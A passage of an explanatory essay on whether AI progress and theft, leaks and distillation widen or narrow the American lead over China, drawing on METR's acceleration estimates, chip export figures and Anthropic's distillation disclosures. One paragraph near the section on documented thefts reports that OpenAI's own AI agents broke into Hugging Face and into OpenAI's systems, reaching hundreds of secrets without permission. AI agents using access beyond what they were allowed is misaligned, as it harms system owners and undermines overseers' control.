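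For a lead to widen, something has to stop the follower from getting the same help from AI with its research. The leader could, for example, keep its best models to itself so that rivals can't use them in their own research. Companies do use new models internally before they release them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies also run their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than outside users have. But keeping a model private for three months gives its owner only a three-month head start, so the leader has to keep producing new ones.

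The follower may also lack the chips to make full use of a good model. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it can run only about a tenth as many copies of the same model to do research, and it has fewer chips left for experiments.

The Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), thinks that American companies may be getting harder to catch, for two reasons. They are trying to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs, so knowledge may reach rivals more slowly. They also use those models more and more in their own research, so each model may do more to help build the next. Qi adds that there is not yet enough evidence to conclude that American research has become structurally faster.

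### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the loop comes from METR, which examined Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, staffing, AI use and the computing power used for training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals.

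Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic thus made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from other developers, the figure drops to 1.4, perhaps because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because its rivals tune their models more closely to the tests. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

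Released models alone show less of this. Mowshowitz points out that their record could be read as a steady trend with one sudden jump at Mythos. That reading no longer fits the data once METR adds Anthropic's unreleased models.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models is not the explanation, but it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that companies also need computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, companies gain more by giving them extra chips to test their ideas. When Tadepalli accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. In that case, a follower with enough chips could copy much of what looks like self-improvement.

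Progress has also sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that growth in its index almost doubled in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to those models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it already includes nearly all of that change. Reasoning models alone therefore cannot easily explain a second doubling, but another new training method might explain part of it.

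Readers cannot check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This lends some support to both forecasts. Anthropic evidently thinks that rivals would benefit from learning its methods, as people who expect a lead to fade would predict, and that it can still keep some of those methods secret.

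In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July. METR did not find that AI is improving itself without people. Anthropic's systems cannot yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, though the company's researchers see early signs that this could change soon. The lead over China depends just as much on how far Chinese companies have sped up, but METR studied only one American company, and there is no comparable study of Chinese ones.

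### Could software keep accelerating without more chips?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI progress could keep speeding up even if nobody added any chips. If AI systems could do all the research needed to improve AI software, a better algorithm would let the same chips do more or better research, which would lead to further improvements. But discoveries also get harder to make, so progress would keep speeding up only if the improvements outweighed the growing difficulty.

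A simple version of the argument uses a single number, *r*, which is how many times software performance doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. Suppose that the speed of research is proportional to software performance. Each doubling of performance then multiplies its growth rate by 2<sup>(*r* − 1)/*r*</sup>. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about eight and a half months and the third takes six. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 0.5, the second takes 24 months and the third takes 48. Eth and Davidson conclude from the record of past improvements in algorithms that the feedback from better software to faster research could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

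Diminishing returns to AI research are already steep, as a calculation by Ajeya Cotra of METR shows. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled and estimates how much faster its researchers must be working. Ability grows with both algorithms and training compute, so if the growth of training compute has not changed, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms require both research labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, research labour must have risen by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because the easiest discoveries have already been made, Cotra's rough guess for the present is ten times. Staff at Anthropic informally put it at about 12.

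On these figures, ten times as much effective labour has only doubled the speed. Each discovery also takes more work than the last, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. The reply is that AI's contribution has been growing. In March 2026 the median respondent in a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Such reports are unreliable, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, but an increase from about four times to about 12 times within the year would be large even if both numbers are too high.

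Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is harder for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic acknowledges that the trends it reports could level off, for example if more data and computing power do not produce good research judgment, though it thinks this unlikely.

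A second objection is that thousands of AI researchers are of little use if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>. With the same chips, ten times the labour gives only about 3.5 times the progress. If more thought cannot replace experiments at all, the supply of chips would set a hard limit on the rate of progress. Training a large model from scratch also takes months, however clever its designers are.

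Eth and Davidson think there are ways around both problems. Researchers can, for instance, test ideas on small models and improve an existing model instead of starting again. More efficient algorithms also make each experiment take less computation. It is hard to know how much this would help, because some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, as Anthropic's agents found in their supervision project.

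The objection about experiments makes a runaway loop less likely, but it does not weaken the leader's position, because if progress depends on chips, the side with more of them has the advantage. In Greenblatt's formula, a leader with ten times the follower's research compute and the same labour makes software progress about 2.8 times as fast. Once AI systems do most of the research, the labour runs on chips as well. Ten times the chips could then supply ten times the research compute and ten times the labour, and so make progress ten times as fast at any given level of difficulty.

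### Revenue and experience

The economic route that Sytsma describes, in which income from customers pays for more chips, does not depend on the research loop. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue tripled in three months in early 2026, a rate that would multiply it by 81 in a year. Investors also provide money. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its November 2026 stock market debut, which Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, had expected to be perhaps the biggest ever.

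Money is only useful to the extent that there are chips to buy. Todd doubted that Anthropic could keep growing so fast, because there was not enough computing power. A trailing state that treats AI as a national priority can also use public money to make up for its companies' lower revenue. China is probably limited more by the supply of chips than by the money to pay for them.

Chinese developers have also won customers by charging less. Qi thinks this advantage is shrinking, since some models from OpenAI and Google now combine high ability with a low cost per task. If that continues, the leader would take some customers whose spending might otherwise have funded the follower's research.

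Customers can give an AI company training data as well as income. Qi explains that when a model repairs a large program, the record of how it found the fault, ran tests and recovered from its mistakes may be more valuable as training data than the finished code. A company whose models do more of this work can collect more of these records, where its customers allow it, and use them to train its next model.

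This route could favour either side, because experience in one field does not always help in another. American companies lead in software agents, but Qi expects China's huge manufacturing sector to supply data for robots, and notes that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is strong in video generation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also says that China is most likely to dominate in practical applications. The American lead could therefore widen in coding, which matters most for the research loop, while China moves ahead in factories.

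### Chips, export controls and smuggling

Chips matter for all of these routes, and the American advantage has been largest in chips. In late 2025 Astral Codex Ten estimated that the United States had ten times China's computing power, and equated this with a lead of one to two years. After the United States sharply restricted exports of advanced chips in 2023, Chinese developers relied mainly on American chips that they had already stockpiled or that smugglers brought in through other countries, especially Singapore and Malaysia.

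How quickly the difference grows depends heavily on policy. The same article reports projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without chip smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If Washington also allowed Nvidia, the main American designer of AI chips, to sell advanced chips to China, the ratio would fall to about two. The American agency responsible for stopping smuggling had about $50 million a year for the task, which experts considered too little.

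Chinese-made chips have not yet closed the gap in computing capacity. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, and the ratio between the two countries' total capacity may be different. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. Astral Codex Ten predicted that China would need a decade or more to solve its chip shortage.

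The shortage may also matter more than it used to. Qi notes that developers now train agents by having them repeatedly attempt the same kinds of task in simulated software environments, which takes a lot of computing power. A Chinese company that finds a cheaper way to do the first stage of training still needs that computing power for this later stage.

A forecast of the gap is therefore partly a forecast of American policy. A Chinese official who expects the gap to close may be counting as much on Nvidia lobbying successfully for looser export controls as on Huawei making better chips. An American official who expects it to widen may be assuming that the controls will stay in place. Two governments could agree about how AI research works and still disagree about how the gap will change over the next five years, only because they expect different American policies.

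### Why better algorithms can help either side

Chips apparently do not explain most of the recent progress, so the chip figures settle less of the argument than they otherwise would. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms account for most of the growth in ability in recent years. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan can see figures that outsiders have to guess. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high.

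A follower with few chips could still train a large model if it knew how to design one. With 50,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, it could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 58 days. Design knowledge spreads more easily than hardware, because an engineer can take an algorithm to a new job, while smugglers have to get each chip across a border. According to Astral Codex Ten, most advances in the United States or China quickly spread to the other country or get stolen. That would help explain why Chinese models have been only about seven months behind on average, when the difference in chips alone might suggest one to two years.

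But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it to find new algorithms, even when the final training run is fairly small. A leader with more chips and better AI researchers should make more discoveries, and it benefits from each one until the follower learns of it. A lead therefore depends more on secrecy when more of the progress comes from algorithms.

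Faster progress in algorithms can shorten the follower's lag while widening the leader's advantage in effective computing power. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's chips and keeps each new algorithm secret for six months. If better algorithms make a given amount of computing power four times as effective every year, the follower is about 26 months behind, 20 because it has fewer chips and six because of the secrecy. If they make it 16 times as effective every year, the follower needs only ten months to make up for having fewer chips, and the total lag falls to 16 months. But six months of secrecy now multiplies the leader's advantage by four instead of two, so the leader has 40 times the follower's effective computing power instead of 20 times.

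## How followers catch up through imitation, leaks and theft

Rivals have usually needed only months to learn or reproduce the leader's advances in AI. Followers can get much of what they need from public or legal sources and may be able to steal some of the rest.

### Why following costs less than leading

A follower starts out knowing that a result is possible. Suppose ten approaches to a problem look equally promising, each costs $100 million to test, and a solution would be worth $1 billion. A company that sees only a 10 percent chance that one of them works should not begin, because each test has a 1 percent chance of finding the solution and is therefore worth only $10 million. Once a rival has shown that one approach works, the search makes sense even for a company that doesn't know which one. It will need five or six tests on average, costing $550 million. If it also finds out which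 approach the rival used, it pays only $100 million.

Outsiders can work out some ideas from the finished product. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives reasoning models as an example of an idea that is easy to notice and reverse-engineer. Anyone who used one could see that it took longer and gave better answers. A subtle change in training may leave no such trace, but people who know about it can still pass it on. Helen Toner, who heads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that a research secret may be a single sentence, and that researchers often take such secrets with them when they move to another company or country. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, by her colleague Lohn (2026), describes how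 China has both tempted and coerced AI researchers to move there, and has benefited from American policies that discourage foreign researchers.

Each year, published research reduces the computing power a follower needs to match an earlier result. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a follower that starts a year after the leader needs about a third as much computing power for the same result, if it knows the new algorithms.

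The work before the final training run can cost far more than the run itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final run for its V3 model used $5.6 million of computing time. That figure left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, though the hardware also served other projects. DeepSeek published the model's weights and a description of its methods, so other developers could skip some of the earlier work.

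However, followers no longer learn much from the leader through open weights like these. Lohn notes that Chinese companies have overtaken American companies in open models, while the best American models are closed. A Chinese developer that wants a strong model to study and build on will probably start from another Chinese model, and American companies use Chinese open models too.

Leading may also get harder over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if extra computing power and data bring smaller and smaller gains, pushing the frontier forward takes more effort than catching up with it. They accept that AI systems that keep finding better algorithms might overcome this.

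### How long it has taken to match leading models

Several comparisons give dates for both the original model and the one that matched it.

| Leading model | Model that matched it | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 16 months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 7 months |
| o1-preview, the first reasoning model (September 2024) | DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 4 months |
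| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | GLM-5.2 (2026), on narrow hacking tasks | 4.3 months |

The first two rows are based on a comparison of open and closed models by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Llama comes from the American company Meta, so its row shows how long an idea takes to spread between companies, not between countries. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the overall gap was smallest around the release of R1.

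The last row comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, which ran 70 tests of narrow hacking skills and found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6 (Import AI, 2026). On a longer exercise that required chaining many steps into a complete attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. Followers may therefore match separate skills sooner than the ability to combine them.

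The evidence is mixed on whether reproduction is still getting faster. The institute put recent open models four to seven months behind on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But on Epoch AI's general index, open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier estimate.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). But when the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3's hacking skills, it was well behind the leading American models. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, they averaged 76.2 percent and K3 scored 32.2 percent, The Decoder reports. K3 did not reach the most severe level of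 attack on any of the 41 tasks.

Five weeks is also too short to copy a large model, since training one from scratch takes months. Moonshot must have been working on K3 long before it could have learned anything from Fable 5. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that distillation could not explain away K3's performance (*Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026). Toner likewise warns against assuming that Chinese progress rests only on theft. Part of what looks like fast following is therefore independent research that started from the same public knowledge, and better secrecy would do little to slow that research.

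### Using the leader's model to build the next one

Parker Whitfill, who works on the economics of AI, has questioned whether only the leader would benefit from recursive self-improvement, as people who expect it to secure a lead often assume. Suppose OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A follower could then use GPT-8 to train its own GPT-9 without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8, and it might even take the lead.

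Access to the leader's models can stop a follower from falling further behind, even if it never overtakes the leader. Suppose each round of research takes the leader six months and the follower nine, because the follower has fewer chips. If each side uses only its own models, the follower falls three months further behind every round. Now suppose the leader sells access to each model three months after finishing it, and the follower can buy as much as it needs. The follower can then start every round from the leader's latest product, so its lag stops growing at six months. Three of those months come from waiting for the release and three from working more slowly.

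The leader can respond by keeping its best models for its own research and selling weaker ones, or models that are good at only a few things. It could also limit how much outsiders can run a model, which would hamper ordinary customers less than a rival that wants to run thousands of AI researchers. A ban on using the models to help competitors would be harder to enforce, because research for a rival model looks much like other programming.

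All of these measures have drawbacks for the leader. A company that holds back its best model gives up income that could have paid for chips, and may lose customers to a domestic competitor. It also can't learn from how users interact with that model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that training directly on live user feedback could give closed models a clear lead over open ones. Toner warns that stricter checks on how customers use a model would also block some legitimate work.

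Secrecy can also increase the temptation to steal. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, Lohn pointed out that stealing the model was the only way for China to find out what it could do. Governments also have to decide whether to restrict access. The United States temporarily imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and at first told OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to selected partners. Fortune wrote that K3's success might lead Washington to loosen such controls to help American companies stay ahead, or might encourage those who want to restrict China further.

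There is little public evidence on how far internal models are ahead of released ones. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public two months later. That delay doesn't include the time when only Anthropic's staff could use the model. One case is weak evidence about other companies or later models, and American companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose. Toner wants them to report how much they use AI, including unreleased models, in their own research. Such reports would help a government judge whether Whitfill's argument applies, since it depends on the leader continuing to sell models nearly as good as those it uses itself.

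### Stolen weights, stolen methods and continuing leaks

Stolen weights give a thief one finished system, but a stolen research method can improve several generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some methods more valuable than any single model, but only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to use them.

Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the follower gains 10, and the gap today is 8 points. Suppose also that a set of stolen methods would raise the follower's pace to 13 points a year for two years, until the methods go out of date, while a continuing leak would keep it at 14.

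| What the follower steals | Gap just after the theft | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Model weights, once | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Research methods, once | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Research methods, continuously | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Stealing the leader's model weights closes the gap at once, but the gap reopens because the follower's own research is no faster than before. A continuing leak of methods never closes the gap, but after four years it leaves the follower closer to the leader than either single theft does. A government should therefore fear the loss of weights most when planning for the next crisis, but worry more about a steady loss of methods when planning for the next decade.

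The distinction is less sharp if the stolen model is good at AI research, because its weights would then speed up the follower's research too. Weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them. The leader's internal research models are therefore especially tempting targets, and The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* calls for more protection for unreleased models.

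*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that stealing weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That estimate seems too high for a theft by China today. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind, so a stolen copy of a released American model would save China roughly that much time. A theft would save years only if the leader had first built a lead of years, or had far better models that it hadn't released.

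A secret can also lose its value without any theft. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness, a series of essays, that laboratories had to protect their research methods years before their model weights, because they were already developing the breakthroughs that AGI would need. One of the methods he listed was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It became the basis of reasoning models, and DeepSeek published its own version about seven months after the essays appeared.

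It is unclear from history how long secrecy can delay followers. Kokotajlo took the four years between the American and Soviet atomic bombs as a sign that a leader can stay ahead for long enough to matter, while Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, cites the same gap as a sign that even a dramatic lead soon ends.

### Why stolen weights are worth less without chips

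A thief avoids the cost of training a model but still has to pay to run it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers what happens if developers stop making training runs much larger and instead let models use 100 times as much computing power to answer. Theft would then save only the training cost, which falls about fourfold each year for a model of fixed ability. If training costs $100 million and a year of large-scale use costs $900 million, theft reduces the thief's first-year costs by only a tenth.

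A follower short of chips could not use a stolen model as widely as its owner does to serve customers or do AI research. But some uses need few copies of the model. For example, a small team could use it to look for weaknesses in an enemy's computer systems. Lohn thinks such tactical uses have recently given China a stronger motive to steal American models.

### What the documented cases show

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Such thefts could still have happened, because a company might not notice one or might not announce it.

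The best-documented theft of AI secrets involves Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied more than 2,000 pages of the company's confidential documents in 2022 and 2023. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the documents as detailing Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and does not mention model weights. While still at Google, Ding was setting up an AI company in China and told investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

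In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, a crime that requires a link to a foreign government. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (MLex, 2026) reports that the judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked with the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one year minus a day. *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (MLex, 2026) reports that Ding's lawyers cited the judge's finding that he had never used the documents to build a product.

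The case is good evidence that one employee could take a large amount of valuable information from one of the world's richest technology companies, but it is not evidence that the Chinese state organised the theft or that any Chinese AI system improved because of it.

In other incidents, too, no transfer from the leader to the follower has been proven. In 2023 an intruder read OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. Toner, who describes the breach, does not attribute it to any government. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies. Much of that data could help train advanced models, so a laboratory's secrets can leak through its suppliers even if its own systems are secure. Around the same time, source code for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code leaked.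 Lohn notes that the code included a feature designed to spoil the training of models meant to copy the product, so the leak exposed one of the company's defences against imitation.

International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and also got into OpenAI's systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets. The incidents came to light in August and involved no rival government. But a company whose own agents can reach its secrets without permission has reason to doubt that those secrets are safe from a skilled intruder.

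### How well laboratories protect their secrets

Security specialists rate the protection of model weights on a five-level scale from a RAND report. At level five, a company could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that most observers put AI companies at level two or three, and that companies could not reach level four or five within a few months. They concluded that companies could not yet prevent theft by states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. It adds that some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminals and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

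Research methods are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and memories. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even weak adversaries could exploit human failings, including employees who talk too freely. Lohn observes that thieves who took blueprints in the past often lacked the practical experience needed to use them, because it existed only in engineers' heads. AI may make that experience easier to steal, because companies write more of it down as they hand more work to AI agents.

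If the follower expects to catch up by theft, its forecast depends partly on how much security the leader is willing to adopt. The strictest security might require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on travel, and would also require keeping most researchers from seeing a whole project. Researchers who cannot talk freely probably make discoveries more slowly. In the example of the continuing leak, stopping the leak would cut the follower's pace from 14 points a year to 10, so the security measures would widen the gap only if they slowed the leader by less than 4 points a year.

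## How distillation transfers ability from a leading model

Distillation lets a follower learn from the leader's models without breaking into a laboratory. Anthropic forbids this use of its Claude models and doesn't sell access to them in China, but developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

### How one model learns from another

A language model writes text in short pieces called tokens, one at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. To distil a strong model (the teacher), a developer collects its outputs and adjusts the weights of a weaker model (the student) until the student gives a high probability to the tokens the teacher wrote. Training does this by reducing the sum of −log *p* over those tokens, where *p* is the student's probability for each one. The teacher's outputs can be final answers, the reasoning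 it wrote before answering, or full records of long tasks.

The main alternative to distillation is reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek compared the two methods in its January 2025 paper on R1, starting from an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. It trained one version by reinforcement learning and another on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had written. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

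| Model | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba model after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Alibaba model after distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 itself | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Distillation won on all three tests, but the student never matched its teacher.

A student may need very few examples. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained another Alibaba model of the same size on 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The student solved 8 of 30 competition problems before training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer. The Google model solved 18. Training on all 59,000 examples the researchers had collected, instead of the best 1,000, raised the student's score only from 15 to 16. The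 student probably had most of the necessary knowledge already, and the examples taught it to work through problems at length.

### What transfers well and what transfers badly

Distillation transfers a way of reasoning more easily than it transfers knowledge. In DeepSeek's experiment, it closed 78 percent of the gap between the self-taught model and R1 in mathematics, but only 43 percent in science, where the questions depend more on knowledge. An earlier paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023), found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style and impressed human raters, but hardly improved on tasks that those answers did not cover.

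Reasoning ability can also transfer to subjects that the training examples barely mention. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's own experiments found this for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking. It also reports that fewer exchanges than Anthropic's rivals have collected can produce significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent work. Anthropic published no figures for either claim, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments above.

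According to Anthropic, distillation does not transfer a model's safeguards. A rival collects the leading model's useful answers, and a model trained on those answers is unlikely to learn when the leading model would refuse.

### Why records of long tasks are worth more than answers

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will finish about one attempt in 87, while one that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will finish about two in three. A developer using the weaker model therefore needs about 87 attempts, on average, to get one success to learn from, while a developer using the stronger model needs only one or two. The record of each success also contains 20 correct steps, most of which the final answer alone wouldn't show.

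Records of a teacher model's work cover only the situations the teacher got into. If a student model that only imitates these records makes a mistake the teacher didn't make, it may soon be in a situation that none of them covers. The student learns more if the teacher comments on the student's own attempts.

In Alibaba's 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models, a small model that had only imitated its teacher's outputs scored 55.0 percent on competition mathematics. Adding reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 hours of chip time. Training the student instead on the teacher's probabilities for each token in the student's own attempts raised the score to 74.4 percent and took only 1,800 hours.

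Alibaba could do this because it owned the teacher model. A company that buys access to a closed model usually gets only text, but it can still use that model to grade its student model's outputs. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek used Claude this way.

### Anthropic's two disclosures

In that February 2026 report, its first large disclosure, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies.

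| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
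| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |
| SenseTime | – | no count | – |

Most of the campaigns were aimed at reasoning, coding and agent work. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three versions of its Qwen models. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, so those customers got Claude's answers when they thought they were using a Chinese model. The two companies also kept exchanges for training.

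Anthropic made the attribution itself. It says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also says the details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check most of this. Qi notes that the Chinese companies have not publicly confirmed all the details, and that nobody outside them can say how much distillation improved their models. TechInformed reports that OpenAI similarly accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories in a February 2026 memo to a US congressional committee.

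The accusers have also been challenged over their own methods. Fortune discussed the boundary between theft and standard industry practice, and Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over the books it used.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of their effect. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 well-chosen examples, so the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February could matter, though they are far fewer than Alibaba's 151 million. A single long task can also take a hundred exchanges. At that rate, Alibaba's total would amount to about 1.5 million tasks.

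### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026), by the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), counts at least 44.8 million exchanges by four companies through about 49,000 accounts. This total comes from Anthropic's disclosures in February and June, so it leaves out the much larger numbers from September.

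SCSP compares these campaigns with Epoch AI's index. It roughly estimates from the chart that the American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation", because test scores don't show how much of the ability was copied and how much came from Chinese engineering. The timing does not suggest a simple link either. The lead was smallest more than a year before Anthropic's first disclosure, although OpenAI was already complaining of distillation in early 2025.

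Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid advances of these Chinese companies depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It has long supported export controls on chips, and it used this claim to counter the argument that Chinese progress shows the controls don't work. It also describes Chinese researchers as world-class and says a shortage of computing power is what holds them back.

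*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) takes the opposite view, that people have "oversold" distillation from the best American models. It accepts that these models' outputs are efficient for getting another model started on reasoning, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress or that losing access to them would slow it much. One reason to agree is that a company with a good reasoning model can use it to generate its own starting examples, as DeepSeek did for the Alibaba model.

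The investment firm Sequoia Capital takes a middle position in *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. It credits Chinese companies with strong researchers, substantial computing power and good base models, which have not yet had the later training that makes them useful as assistants and agents. In the firm's view, distillation mainly shortens that expensive last stage. aiproem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports a similar account from people in China's AI industry, who say companies start from an open DeepSeek base model and do the later training themselves.

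Sequoia's account seems the most plausible. It fits the experiments, in which a student built on a capable base model gained a great deal from a few examples. It also explains how distillation could add little to a model's total ability but still account for much of its rank among the best models. But nobody has published the experiment that would settle the question, in which the same large model is trained with and without outputs from American models.

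### Can a follower overtake by distillation?

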